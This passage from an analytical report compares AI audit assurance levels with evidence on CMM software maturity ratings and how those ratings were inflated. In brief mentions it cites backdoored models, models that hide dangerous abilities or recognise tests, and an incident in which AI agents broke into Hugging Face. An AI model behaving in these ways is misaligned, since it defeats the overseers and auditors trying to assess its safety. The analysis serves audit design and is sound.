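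At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They see samples of training and testing logs, and records of the company's decisions and how it allocated its computing power. They rerun some of the company's evaluations and compare what staff say with what the policies require. They can then conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They can also detect sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. This is the lowest level at which an auditor would be likely to come across the 2,000 unlogged runs, and only if her sample included internal agents.

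AAL-3 puts all of the company's activities in scope by default. Auditors have full access to every model, monitor training and deployment continuously, and may examine any decision. Someone other than the company must pay them. A typical conclusion, based on compute accounting, is that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. An auditor at this level should therefore discover that 2,000 runs are missing even if nobody mentions them.

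AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs, and take apart samples of the hardware to look for modifications. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and intend it for uses such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons:

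- **Completeness.** Auditors have to know that nothing important is missing. Switching off a safety feature takes a moment, and someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Both could have serious consequences while leaving little trace.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A conclusion that was true on Monday may be false on Tuesday, so auditors need a system that detects the change and prompts them to look again.
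- **Secrecy.** The information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but they still need too much computing to be practical at scale. Secure environments that protect both parties had worked only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Since then, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive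 had pledged.

Two of the three obstacles depend partly on the developer's processes. An auditor can't continuously monitor changes at a company that doesn't track them, whereas better cryptography would ease the secrecy problem at any company.

### Access or readiness?

The levels officially describe how confident the auditors are, and Brundage and colleagues define them by the audit's length, access and methods. But much of what they list under access consists of records, such as decision logs and compute accounts, which a company can provide only if it has kept them.

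The higher levels require both access for the auditors and readiness on the developer's part, and the weaker of the two limits how far the auditors can get. Suppose one developer lets its auditors examine the model's internals and interview anyone, but its staff never recorded which training runs used which computers. These auditors have the access for AAL-3 but can't reach its conclusions. A second developer keeps immaculate records but gives its auditors access only to the model, through an ordinary connection. Those auditors can't go beyond AAL-1.

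A reader can't tell from the level alone which of the two was lacking. If an audit is reported as AAL-1, the company may have refused to share its logs or may never have kept any, and the remedies are quite different. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditors left out and why, and they give lack of resources, irrelevance and denial of access as example reasons. Those reasons should also include that the record does not exist.

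*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that key AI companies have promised to let evaluators into their operations. The simplest example of the difference between access and evidence is a developer that gives auditors full access but has no compute records. The auditors can't say how many models the company trained, even though it has withheld nothing.

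Charnock and colleagues' three access levels are a useful comparison because they cover only what the evaluator receives: access to the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflicted | At least 20 business days |
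| AL2 | Grey-box: also retrain the model on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind its answers | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings and its filters | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The two schemes use similar steps for model access, from black-box to grey-box to white-box, but differ in what they cover beyond the model. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for dangerous-capability tests, so none of them includes compute accounts or records of who approved a release. An evaluator with complete AL3 access could probably judge what a model can do and whether it is hiding anything, but might still be unable to tell whether safeguards covered every internal agent or whether managers followed their policy.

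AL3 also assumes some process maturity without grading it. A developer can share full internal reports only if its staff wrote them. Charnock and colleagues discuss a developer's readiness in terms of whether it has enough skilled staff to arrange access securely, and they suggest appointing someone to coordinate the evaluation. They think the leading companies can clearly reach AL2 today. They may be right about security and staffing, but the shared descriptions may still not match what the engineers did.

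They also argue that different kinds of access don't substitute for each other, which counts against putting too much weight on records. Some hidden flaws, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when given a secret phrase, are very hard to find from the outside even with the full training data, but easier to find with access to the model's internals. A developer with perfect documentation could still prevent an effective audit by restricting access to the model.

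### Can direct testing do without a mature developer?

An evaluator might object that most of these records are unnecessary, because people want to know whether a model is dangerous and she can find that out by testing it. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Manheim adds that even bad evaluations give some information, and that policymakers would otherwise decide with no evidence.

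This objection is right about the checkpoint under test, so the strong thesis fails. A demonstrated danger is also often the most urgent finding an audit can report. If a model helps an evaluator design a weapon, people can act on that result without first seeing the developer's records of its release decision.

Direct testing is much weaker at giving reassurance. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should mainly examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about every part she examines and wrong about the total risk. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it use tools over many steps. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the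 safeguards the auditor tested.

External testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

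*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* goes further and compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety it says nobody can judge from the finished product alone. It adds that an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a perceptible sign in the final model. But drug regulators rely heavily on trials of the drug itself as well as on inspections of how companies make it, so the comparison with medicines supports adding process audits without reducing product testing.

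These arguments show that testing a model leaves out a great deal, but not that poor records are the obstacle, since a company might have excellent records and refuse to share them. Embedded evaluators could also make up for some bad record-keeping. They can watch internal agents at work and keep their own logs, and after a quarter they will depend less on the company's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to examine training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as the models. But if nobody at the company has a full list of the agents it runs, evaluators may watch the wrong ones, and they can't recover missing logs from before they started.

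*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes two kinds of assessment that need different amounts of documentation. In "robustness" assessments, outsiders apply their own methods to a model. If the testing is open-ended, a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough. In "confirmation" assessments, outsiders check the developer's own work. To repeat a test, they may need a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum admits that this is often difficult to achieve. When outsiders succeed, they often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how staff ran the test or results that change with small differences in wording. Companies with the worst documentation are presumably the most likely to have made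 such errors and the hardest to check for them.

The Forum also warns that documents describe the intended design, which is not necessarily how a system operates. An auditor who reads that every internal agent has a monitor learns only that this was the plan. She needs logs or a test of the monitors to find out whether they were running.

These points support the Forum's position that outside assessment complements a company's internal processes and can't replace them. An outside team that visits for a month can't stop an engineer from switching off a filter the following week. However, the Forum's members are the companies that outsiders would assess, and the Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This limit is sensible when an evaluator wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it works badly for claims about completeness, because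 an auditor who sees only the files the company considers relevant can't discover that the company has left something out.

Even with good records and generous access, someone must still decide what to audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. AI safety audits could have just as little effect if companies and auditors settle on the claims that are easiest to support. An audit of what one checkpoint did in a test is cheap and quick and needs almost nothing from the developer, so it is tempting to do only that and let readers assume that broader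 safety claims also hold.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* proposes a standing body to keep audit standards current, since fixed rules quickly become outdated in this field. The paper's example is ChatGPT, which got a new underlying model and then image abilities in less than a year. Such a board could also decide which records developers must keep, perhaps beginning with a fingerprint of every released model and a list of every internal deployment. It could require more records as developers find new ways to use their models, but each requirement would only help auditors check what happened after it took effect.

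## Statistical studies of software process maturity

Anyone who wants AI developers to reach a certain level of process maturity before an audit needs a way to measure it. Software researchers spent much of the 1990s and 2000s testing whether ratings on the best-known measures, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and similar scales, were consistent, and whether organisations with higher ratings wrote better software. The answer to both questions is mostly yes, though the evidence has large gaps. Neither finding directly shows that mature organisations are easier to audit.

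### Are the ratings consistent?

The process areas at one CMM level, such as project planning and quality assurance at level 2, are supposed to belong together, so an organisation that satisfies one should usually satisfy the others. Jung and Goldenson tested this in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (2002), a study for the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the CMM. They used 676 appraisals that authorised appraisers had reported to the institute between January 2000 and April 2002. A typical appraisal covered four projects and about 30 interviewees.

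Their measure was Cronbach's alpha. It is 0 if passing one area makes an organisation no likelier to pass another, and 1 if organisations always pass or fail all the areas together. In its simplest form it depends on the number of areas, *N*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

α = N × r ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

For five areas at level 2, Cronbach's alpha was 0.95, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.79 between them. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.9 when important decisions depend on a score. The level 3 areas also met that threshold, as did the areas at levels 4 and 5 taken together. Jung and Goldenson could not separate levels 4 and 5 statistically, so their data gave little support for treating the two levels as different stages.

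Alpha can be high for uninteresting reasons. Among the 156 organisations with marks for levels 2 to 4, alpha for the five level 2 areas was a perfect 1. But 155 of them were rated level 2 or above, which required satisfying all five areas, so the perfect score depends on the one organisation that failed them all.

A bigger problem is that the same team marked every area in an appraisal. If a team decided early on that an organisation deserved level 2, it might have settled doubtful cases to fit that level, and alpha would be high even if another team would have disagreed. Jung and Goldenson think the most likely explanation for the high figures is that well-trained appraisers used a standard method. Their data can't confirm this, because each appraisal has only one set of marks.

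Other researchers did compare independent marks, mostly in trials of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard for rating software processes that came out of a project called SPICE. They split an assessment team into two groups. Both groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, and then each rated the processes separately on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would happen by chance:

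kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups give the same rating 73% of the time, and chance alone would produce 30% agreement, kappa is 0.43 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.61, which is close to the median in the trials. El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, report that a quarter of the processes had a kappa of 0.44 or less and a quarter had more than 0.78. On a scale used for doctors' diagnoses, a kappa below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent, so agreement was respectable for most processes. However, *Benchmarking Kappa* used a small sample of 70 process ratings to work out what counts as good agreement in this field.

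Agreement also varied by process. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith found that it was generally high but that assessors often disagreed about one practice. In an early trial reported in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, agreement fell below the minimum benchmark for 6 of 15 processes. Consistent bias by an assessor from inside or outside the organisation caused three of these shortfalls.

Because both groups saw the same evidence, the trials tested only whether people interpret the same documents and interviews the same way, not whether two teams that gathered their own evidence would reach the same rating. This matters for AI audits because two auditors can agree on a rating when neither has heard about 2,000 unlogged agent runs.

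Appraisers had the most trouble with the highest maturity levels. Paulk, Goldenson and colleagues wrote in *The 2001 High Maturity Survey* (2001) that the consistency of level 4 and 5 appraisals was still a concern, and that most organisations at those levels had first earned their ratings under a relaxed reading of level 4. They recalled that appraisals at levels 2 and 3 had similar problems in 1990, which a fuller description of those levels largely corrected a year later. Since an AI auditor mostly needs the practices that levels 2 and 3 describe, clear written criteria might greatly improve agreement among assessors.

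### Do higher-rated organisations write better software?

Ratings can be consistent and still be wrong, like El Emam and Goldenson's example of a fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high. To test whether CMM ratings are valid, researchers looked for a link between an organisation's rating and the software it produced.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products the firm developed at higher CMM levels were of higher quality. The extra procedures took work, but the better quality saved more work than they added, so total effort and development time were lower.

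Agrawal and Chari cite a 1.589% increase in quality for every 1% increase in maturity in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*. On that estimate, moving from level 2 to level 3, a 50% increase on the scale, would correspond to a quality gain of roughly 80% to 90%. But the levels are only a ranking, and level 4 isn't twice as mature as level 2 in any clear sense, so the estimate is much less precise than its three decimal places suggest.

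A defect count gives a crash and a misspelled menu the same weight. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) therefore examines which defects were severe, meaning that the system crashed or one of its functions failed. It covers 7,545 defects in one inventory system. The developer built the system over 20 years and rose from maturity level 1 to level 5 in that time, as appraised by teams from outside the site. The table gives the estimated share of severe defects among those that testers found before the customer accepted the software.

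| Type of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Ambiguous requirements | Little difference between levels | Little difference between levels |

Mature processes were associated with fewer severe defects mainly in large or complex projects, which is encouraging for AI because frontier models are both. The association was weaker when requirements were ambiguous, which is less encouraging. An inventory system has a fairly clear job, but nobody can write a complete specification of how a safe model should behave. However, for the 1,355 defects that users found after release, higher maturity levels were associated with a smaller share of severe defects, and ambiguity made no significant difference to this association.

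These results may not be independent. The 2011 data came from the systems integration division of a large IT company, and Harter and Slaughter had earlier used 12 years of records from an IT company's systems integration division. If both datasets came from the same division, several of the best-known positive findings describe one organisation.

Agrawal and Chari's 2007 study covered 37 projects at four companies, all at level 5, the top of the maturity scale. They tested whether staff ability, schedule pressure, changing requirements and several other factors affected effort, development time and defects, and found that only the size of the software did. Their formulas predicted effort and development time with an average error of about 12%, and defects with an average error of about 49%. They concluded that very mature processes even out the effects of most other factors.

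The study's design is too weak to support that conclusion. It had no comparison group of less mature companies, and 37 projects are too few to rule out moderate effects. Customers changed their requirements only seven times per project on average, so the data could reveal little about the effects of frequent changes. The large error for defects also matters for safety, because it suggests that a company can control its costs and schedules without being able to predict how many faults its customers will find.

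El Emam and Goldenson reviewed many earlier studies. The table shows six, including ones by Goldenson and Herbsleb, Krishnan and Kellner, McGarry and colleagues, Clark, and Jones.

| Study | Sample | What went with higher maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Goldenson and Herbsleb | People at appraised organisations, who graded their own organisation's performance | Better schedules, quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale, but no significant link with keeping to budget |
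| Air Force contracts study | Past contracts of the US Air Force | Costs and schedules closer to plan |
| Krishnan and Kellner | 45 projects in one company | Fewer defects, after allowing for size and staff ability |
| McGarry and colleagues | 15 projects in one organisation | No strong link, though every result was in the expected direction |
| Clark | Data from 50 organisations | Less effort, after allowing for size and staff experience |
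| Jones | Clients of one consultancy, on its own seven-level scale | From bottom to top, a 350% increase in productivity, 90% fewer defects and 70% shorter schedules |

The most dramatic figures, from Jones, depend on some of the weakest data. Many clients had no records of effort, so staff reconstructed the figures from memory. For clients that had never counted defects, the consultancy extrapolated from the counts of similar companies.

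In their review, El Emam and Goldenson conclude that higher maturity tends to go with better performance. Goldenson worked at the institute that created the CMM, but the review includes contrary results. In the SPICE trials, for example, the link appeared mainly in organisations with more than 50 IT staff and was weak in smaller ones. Some studies also found that each further improvement in process brought a smaller gain.

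### The Reasoning survey

The most awkward result for the CMM came from Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch 2004), an article in CIO magazine, reported that Reasoning inspected 89 applications and found the same number of defects on average whether or not the company behind the application claimed a CMM level. Level 5 companies had the highest defect rates. Reasoning then sent the code back to its developers for repair and inspected it again. Only the code from companies that claimed a CMM level had improved.

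Koch doesn't give the size of these differences or the number of level 5 companies, so a few bad programs might explain their poor average. The level 5 companies may also have been writing more difficult software. And automatic inspection finds errors in code but usually can't tell whether the program does what the customer wanted, which a mature process should also help with. Still, Reasoning measured quality the same way for both groups and didn't rely on managers' opinions of their own work. The survey is good evidence against treating a rating as proof of quality. An official at the Software Engineering Institute told Koch that a company could be "a Level 5 organization that produces software that might be garbage".

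The result after repair is more relevant to audits. To fix a reported defect, a company needs someone responsible for the code, a record of which version contains the defect, and a way to check that the change worked. A company without these may do nothing useful with even an excellent report. If AI developers are similar, auditing a mature developer could do more good than auditing an immature one, even when the auditor finds the same problems at both. But companies that cared more about quality may have been more likely both to seek a rating and to take the repairs seriously.

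### Why the link may not be causal

Most of these organisations chose to take part. The 676 in Jung and Goldenson's sample either wanted to improve or had customers who required an appraisal. Only 14% of them were at level 1, although Jung and Goldenson cite research indicating that most software organisations are. The data therefore include few of the disorganised companies that matter most to the question of what audits can establish.

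Companies also rarely publish their failures. El Emam and Goldenson point out that every case study they cite is a success story. In a well-known example, according to Agrawal and Chari, a Motorola software unit cut its defects from 890 to 126 per million lines of code (in a standardised count) as it rose from level 2 to level 5. Better processes may well have been the reason, but a unit that reached level 5 without improving its software would have had little reason to publish its results.

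Studying a single firm avoids some of these problems, because its management, hiring and customers stay much the same. But over 20 years its engineers get better tools and learn more about their system, which could reduce severe defects even if the CMM had no effect. Harter and colleagues (2011) found no significant effect from team experience or turnover. The firm also fell back from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, which helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time. But one brief setback is weak evidence, and other firms may differ.

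Self-reported data can distort the results in either direction. A manager who is proud of the company's processes may overrate its products too, which makes the link between process maturity and product quality look stronger than it is. If companies lie about their ratings, as some did, a real link looks weaker because some of the "level 5" software comes from level 1 companies. The Reasoning survey is vulnerable to this because the companies reported their own levels.

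Even if the measured link between maturity and results is accurate, maturity may not be the cause. A company with talented engineers and ample money will probably write better software, and it can also afford the years of work that a high rating takes. A team whose project is failing may drop its procedures to meet a deadline, so that bad results cause low maturity. El Emam and Goldenson say that none of the studies they reviewed establishes a causal relationship, and that few tried to control for other factors. Some research they cite links results to the ability of individual engineers.

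If highly rated companies have fewer defects, an auditor may not care why, because she can use the rating to help estimate risk either way. But the rating might stop predicting quality if regulators required it, because companies without the talent and money that used to go with a rating would then get one too.

### What this means for an auditor

Better software makes a clean audit more believable, even if the auditor is no better at finding problems. Suppose 10% of a mature developer's models have a dangerous flaw, compared with 40% of an immature developer's. An auditor catches half of the flaws at either developer and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model is still flawed is about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95) at the mature developer and 25% (0.20 ÷ 0.80) at the immature one.

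To reduce that 25% to 5%, she would have to miss only one flaw in 12 instead of one in two. As in the audit risk model, the riskier company needs more testing. If such thorough tests exist, this supports the weak thesis, that immaturity only adds time and cost. They may not exist for dangerous abilities that a model might hide.

To test the middle thesis, that immaturity rules out some conclusions altogether, researchers would have to record what outsiders concluded at mature and immature organisations, and then check which conclusions were correct. None of the studies above did this.

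The closest evidence concerns agreement between assessors. El Emam and Goldenson discuss the hypothesis that mature processes are easier to rate because there is more objective evidence. When researchers asked experienced assessors at a SPICE meeting in 1996 what makes ratings reliable, 92% said that the lead assessor's experience had a high influence, and 62% said the same of the amount of data collected. Only 20% said it of the maturity of the organisation's processes, which ranked second to last among 23 factors. This counts against the hypothesis, but only 26 people responded, and they were giving opinions about process assessment, where missing documents are themselves a finding.

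El Emam and Goldenson also describe an experiment in which assessors of immature processes agreed more if they waited until they had seen all the evidence than if they rated each process straight away. For mature processes the timing made no difference. So assessors could partly make up for immaturity by looking at more evidence before judging. *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement* found that less agreement between assessors went strongly with more effort to settle on final ratings, though only for organisation-wide processes. Both results fit the weak thesis, but assessors who agree can still be wrong.

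Like external auditors, the researchers were outsiders trying to establish facts about software companies, and they had trouble getting the data they needed. El Emam and Goldenson explain that most organisations didn't keep objective data on defects or even accurate records of effort, and that those with low maturity were the least likely to have them. Studies based on such records therefore had to leave out many immature organisations, while Jones filled the gaps with memories and extrapolation. Even at level 5 companies, Agrawal and Chari dropped 4 of their original 41 projects, for reasons such as incomplete or inconsistent data, and had no defect counts for 6 of the remaining 37.

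Reasoning didn't have this problem because it inspected the code itself, but it could not learn anything from that code about earlier versions or the hours spent on them.

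## Reports of inflated maturity ratings

Studies of process maturity depend on companies' maturity ratings, some of which were false. Companies had strong reasons to exaggerate. Koch found in an investigation for CIO magazine that by 2004 many US government agencies wanted software bidders to be at level 3 or above, and outsourcing companies below level 5 risked losing billions of dollars of business. Reaching level 5 from level 1 honestly took seven years on average. An appraisal cost about $100,000, and building the processes cost many times that.

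### Six ways to get a better rating

The 1987 questionnaire was the easiest test to beat. Jesse Martak, who had led a development group in Westinghouse's defence business, told Koch that it was "easy to cram for the test". He thought the 1991 version was much tougher because trained appraisers checked whether staff did what the company said they did. He told his managers that nobody could fake it if the lead appraiser was good. Martak later became a lead appraiser, so he may have been biased in their favour.

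Some companies tried to buy a rating. An appraiser whom Koch calls Jane Smith recalled visiting a company around 1994 that was plainly at level 1. An executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. Another appraiser said that certain Chinese consultancies promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it.

Coaching interviewees was subtler. David Constant, also a lead appraiser, once realised that managers had told every developer what to say. He stopped the interviews and, from then on, named the people he wanted to see just before each interview. He concluded that the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching, so coached interviews don't prove that a rating is wrong. Appraisal teams also had a conflict of interest. Apart from the lead appraiser, their members usually worked for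 the company being appraised, so they had to report on colleagues while their employer hoped for a high level.

Appraisers typically examined 10% to 30% of a company's projects, but every services company Koch interviewed claimed its maturity level for the whole company. An official at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) denied that anyone did this. Koch searched a news database and quickly found four companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, that claimed "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining which projects the appraisers had examined.

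The companies' defence was partly reasonable. An organisation at level 3 or above must have one standard process, so the projects that appraisers see should resemble the others. But some Indian companies were hiring 50 to 60 developers a week, and a standard process has little effect on the work of people who haven't learned it.

Who picks the projects also matters. Suppose a company has 100 projects, and appraisers examine 20 and find that all of them follow the process. If the 20 were a random sample, a buyer could be 95% confident that fewer than 13 of the 100 projects fall short, but if the company chose them, all 80 of the others could fall short.

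Ratings also never expired, so a company could keep advertising its level after it had changed its process, doubled in size or bought a competitor. According to Koch, most experts thought a rating more than two years old was probably out of date.

Finally, a company could lie about its rating. Ron Radice, a lead appraiser and former SEI official, worked with a Chicago firm whose offshore supplier had claimed in 2003 to be at level 4, though nobody had ever appraised it. Customers had trouble catching such lies because the SEI kept appraisal results confidential. The head of an Indian supplier that claimed level 5 said that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof.

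The rise in the number of organisations claiming CMM level 5 could reflect real improvement, cheating, or both. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* reported in 2002 that 86 organisations said they were at level 5, up from one in 1993. The SEI did not guarantee that these claims were accurate. Its data had also grown in that time, from 156 organisations to 1,638, so if the share at level 5 had stayed the same, there would have been ten or eleven in 2002. The larger dataset therefore does not account for about 75 of the claims, but nine years was long enough for many companies to reach level 5 honestly.

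### False, stretched and stale findings

These methods produce three different faults, and all of them could arise in AI audits.

| Fault | In maturity ratings | In an AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | Coached interviews, bought ratings, claims of appraisals that never happened | Staff write the record of a release decision after the auditor asks for it, or give her a safer model than the one customers use |
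| A true finding stretched beyond its scope | Appraisers see 20 projects and the company claims a level for all 100 | Auditors test one model and the company describes itself as independently audited |
| A true finding gone stale | A company advertises a level it earned before it doubled in size | A company still cites a report on its March model in December, after retraining the model and adding new tools |

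Cramming for an appraisal is hard to classify because staff may really follow the procedures they learned for it, but stop when the appraisers leave. The finding would then be accurate for that week but out of date afterwards.

Overstated and outdated findings are probably the greater danger for AI, because they don't require anyone to lie or the auditor to make a mistake. A press officer who has never read the audit report can overstate its conclusion. Large AI developers run many models at once and change them often, so an accurate finding about one model soon covers only a small part of what the company is doing. Auditors can limit both problems by including the model version, the dates and an expiry condition in the conclusion.

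False evidence, however, has become much easier to produce. In 1994 a person had to invent the records of a year's meetings. An AI model can now write them within minutes, including plausible disagreements and follow-up actions. A model that can recognise a test poses a problem similar to the one with the coached developers. Constant could surprise his interviewees by changing the schedule, but an evaluator may not know what lets the model recognise her test.

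### How common was inflation?

Koch's article can't show how many ratings were false. About 220 people had authority to lead CMM appraisals, and he quotes only a handful. Some of those he quotes were anonymous, and several described events at unnamed companies, which makes their accounts hard to check. Nobody counted the honest appraisals. Appraisers also stood to gain from stories about corrupt rivals, which make an honest appraiser look more valuable.

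The SEI had the opposite interest. Its quality manager, Will Hayes, acknowledged only one recent case in which it had revoked a licence, for an improper level 4 rating. This is a minimum count of improper ratings, since the SEI did not monitor what companies claimed.

The evidence of inflation is much better for company-wide claims than for bought ratings. All the services companies that Koch interviewed made company-wide claims in their public marketing, so it's fair to call the practice routine among outsourcing companies. The evidence for bought ratings is an anonymous appraiser's memory of a meeting ten years earlier, a second appraiser's complaint about consultancies, and one revoked licence. Together they make it likely that some appraisers gave out ratings they shouldn't have, but they don't show whether 1% of ratings were corrupt or 20%.

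Defense Department officials later had better evidence, because they could compare ratings with how contractors performed. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues reported in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007) that some suppliers were working below the level they had achieved in a formal appraisal. Data collected by the agency that manages defence contracts confirmed this. Schaeffer and colleagues don't say how many suppliers were involved. Fraud needn't be the cause, because some contractors didn't use their appraised process on new projects or were slow to introduce it, so a buyer could rely on an accurate rating and still get level 1 work.

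### Early doubts about the method

Critics had questioned the ratings long before Koch did. In 1991 Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan argued in the journal IEEE Software that the SEI's grading system was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging a software company. They also doubted that the scoring was statistically reliable.

Humphrey and Curtis replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* (1991) that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations. The SEI told its evaluators not to base contract recommendations on a company's maturity grade. That was a good answer about the SEI's instructions, but buyers used the grades less cautiously. By 2002 the Defense Department was asking contractors on major systems for the equivalent of level 3 or a plan to reduce the risks, according to Route Fifty. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that no department policy required a particular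 level, but many programmes were asking bidders for one.

In their reply, Humphrey and Curtis reported a reliability of 0.9 for the questions about levels 2 and 3. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith point out in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire* that the reply did not explain how the SEI had calculated this figure. They tested answers from two groups of about 40 software maintainers each and also found high reliability.

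This supports Humphrey and Curtis, but it isn't evidence about cheating. The figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures only how well the answers agree with each other. A company that has crammed for the assessment will answer "yes" to every question, so its answers will be perfectly consistent, and if enough companies do this, alpha will rise.

Nine years later, *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) described how contractors manipulated results by being deliberately vague or overwhelming evaluators with detail, by offering unsuitable sample projects, and by coaching staff. Constant described similar coaching to Koch in 2004. Together, the two accounts make it more credible that coaching happened, but not that it was widespread.

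Bollinger and McGowan later softened their critique. In their 2009 update, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, they still called 85 yes-or-no answers "astonishingly sparse" data for a label that could shut a company out of federal contracts. But they accepted CMMI, the successor model, as the best available set of practices that important software projects need, though they insisted that those practices aren't enough by themselves.

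### The repairs

Most of the fixes came with CMMI version 1.2 in 2006 and 2007. The CMMI Institute, which now owns the model, added others later.

| Problem | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the whole company | A disclosure statement names the projects and units that appraisers examined and the share they sampled | Buyers have to read it |
| Convenient choice of projects | Since 2019, the institute's computer system has drawn a random sample | The company supplies the list of projects |
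| Ratings for life | Ratings expire after three years | A company can change a great deal in three years |
| Companies appraising themselves | The lead appraiser must come from another organisation | Other team members may still be employees |
| Claims of ratings never earned | A public website lists valid ratings | Somebody has to check it |
| Improper ratings | The model's owner reviews every appraisal before the company can announce the result, and audits some of them | The routine review is mainly of paperwork |
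| Documents written for the appraisal | Documents must be older than the appraisal | Staff can prepare false ones early, or change the dates |

The disclosure statement was meant to stop exaggerated claims by telling buyers exactly what the appraisers had seen. Schaeffer and colleagues said an earlier version was too vague to be useful. Appraisers also used to write reports of their findings, but one appraiser told Koch that companies made them dilute these into shallow slide presentations, which she called "fluffernutters".

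*Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals* (Hayes, 2006), by the SEI's quality manager, describes the rule about the age of documents and a new certificate for people who lead appraisals at levels 4 and 5. Of the first 84 applications for the certificate that the SEI reviewed, 66 passed, another 9 passed on appeal, and 9 were rejected. Successful applicants still had to take an oral examination.

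Random sampling makes it harder for a company to show appraisers only its best work, but the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025) lets a lead appraiser reject the first two samples, though not the third. In a simplified case, 30 of a company's 100 projects ignore the official process and the system draws five. The chance that a sample contains none of the 30 is 16%, and the chance of getting at least one such sample in three draws is 41%. An appraiser who dislikes all three samples can open a new appraisal, which causes a delay of some weeks.

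The list is a bigger weakness, because a project the company leaves off it can never appear in the sample, just as the unrecorded bills in the furniture wholesaler's drawer could not.

Buyers may also overestimate what the institute's approval of a rating means. According to the CMMI Institute, approval confirms that the appraisal followed the official method, for instance that a certified person led it, the team had the right training and the appraiser submitted all the data. Nobody repeats the appraisal. The institute audits some appraisals more closely, choosing them at random or because of a complaint. It may then review the original documents, question the lead appraiser or watch the appraisal as it happens. The institute pays for the audits it initiates, but the appraised company pays for the appraisal.

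The CMMI Institute's *Data Sufficiency* describes several cases in which companies gave appraisers documents that belonged to another organisation. Appraisers must be able to trace every document to the projects under appraisal. If an appraiser knowingly accepts fraudulent evidence, the institute rejects the appraisal and may withdraw the appraiser's certificate.

### Did the repairs work?

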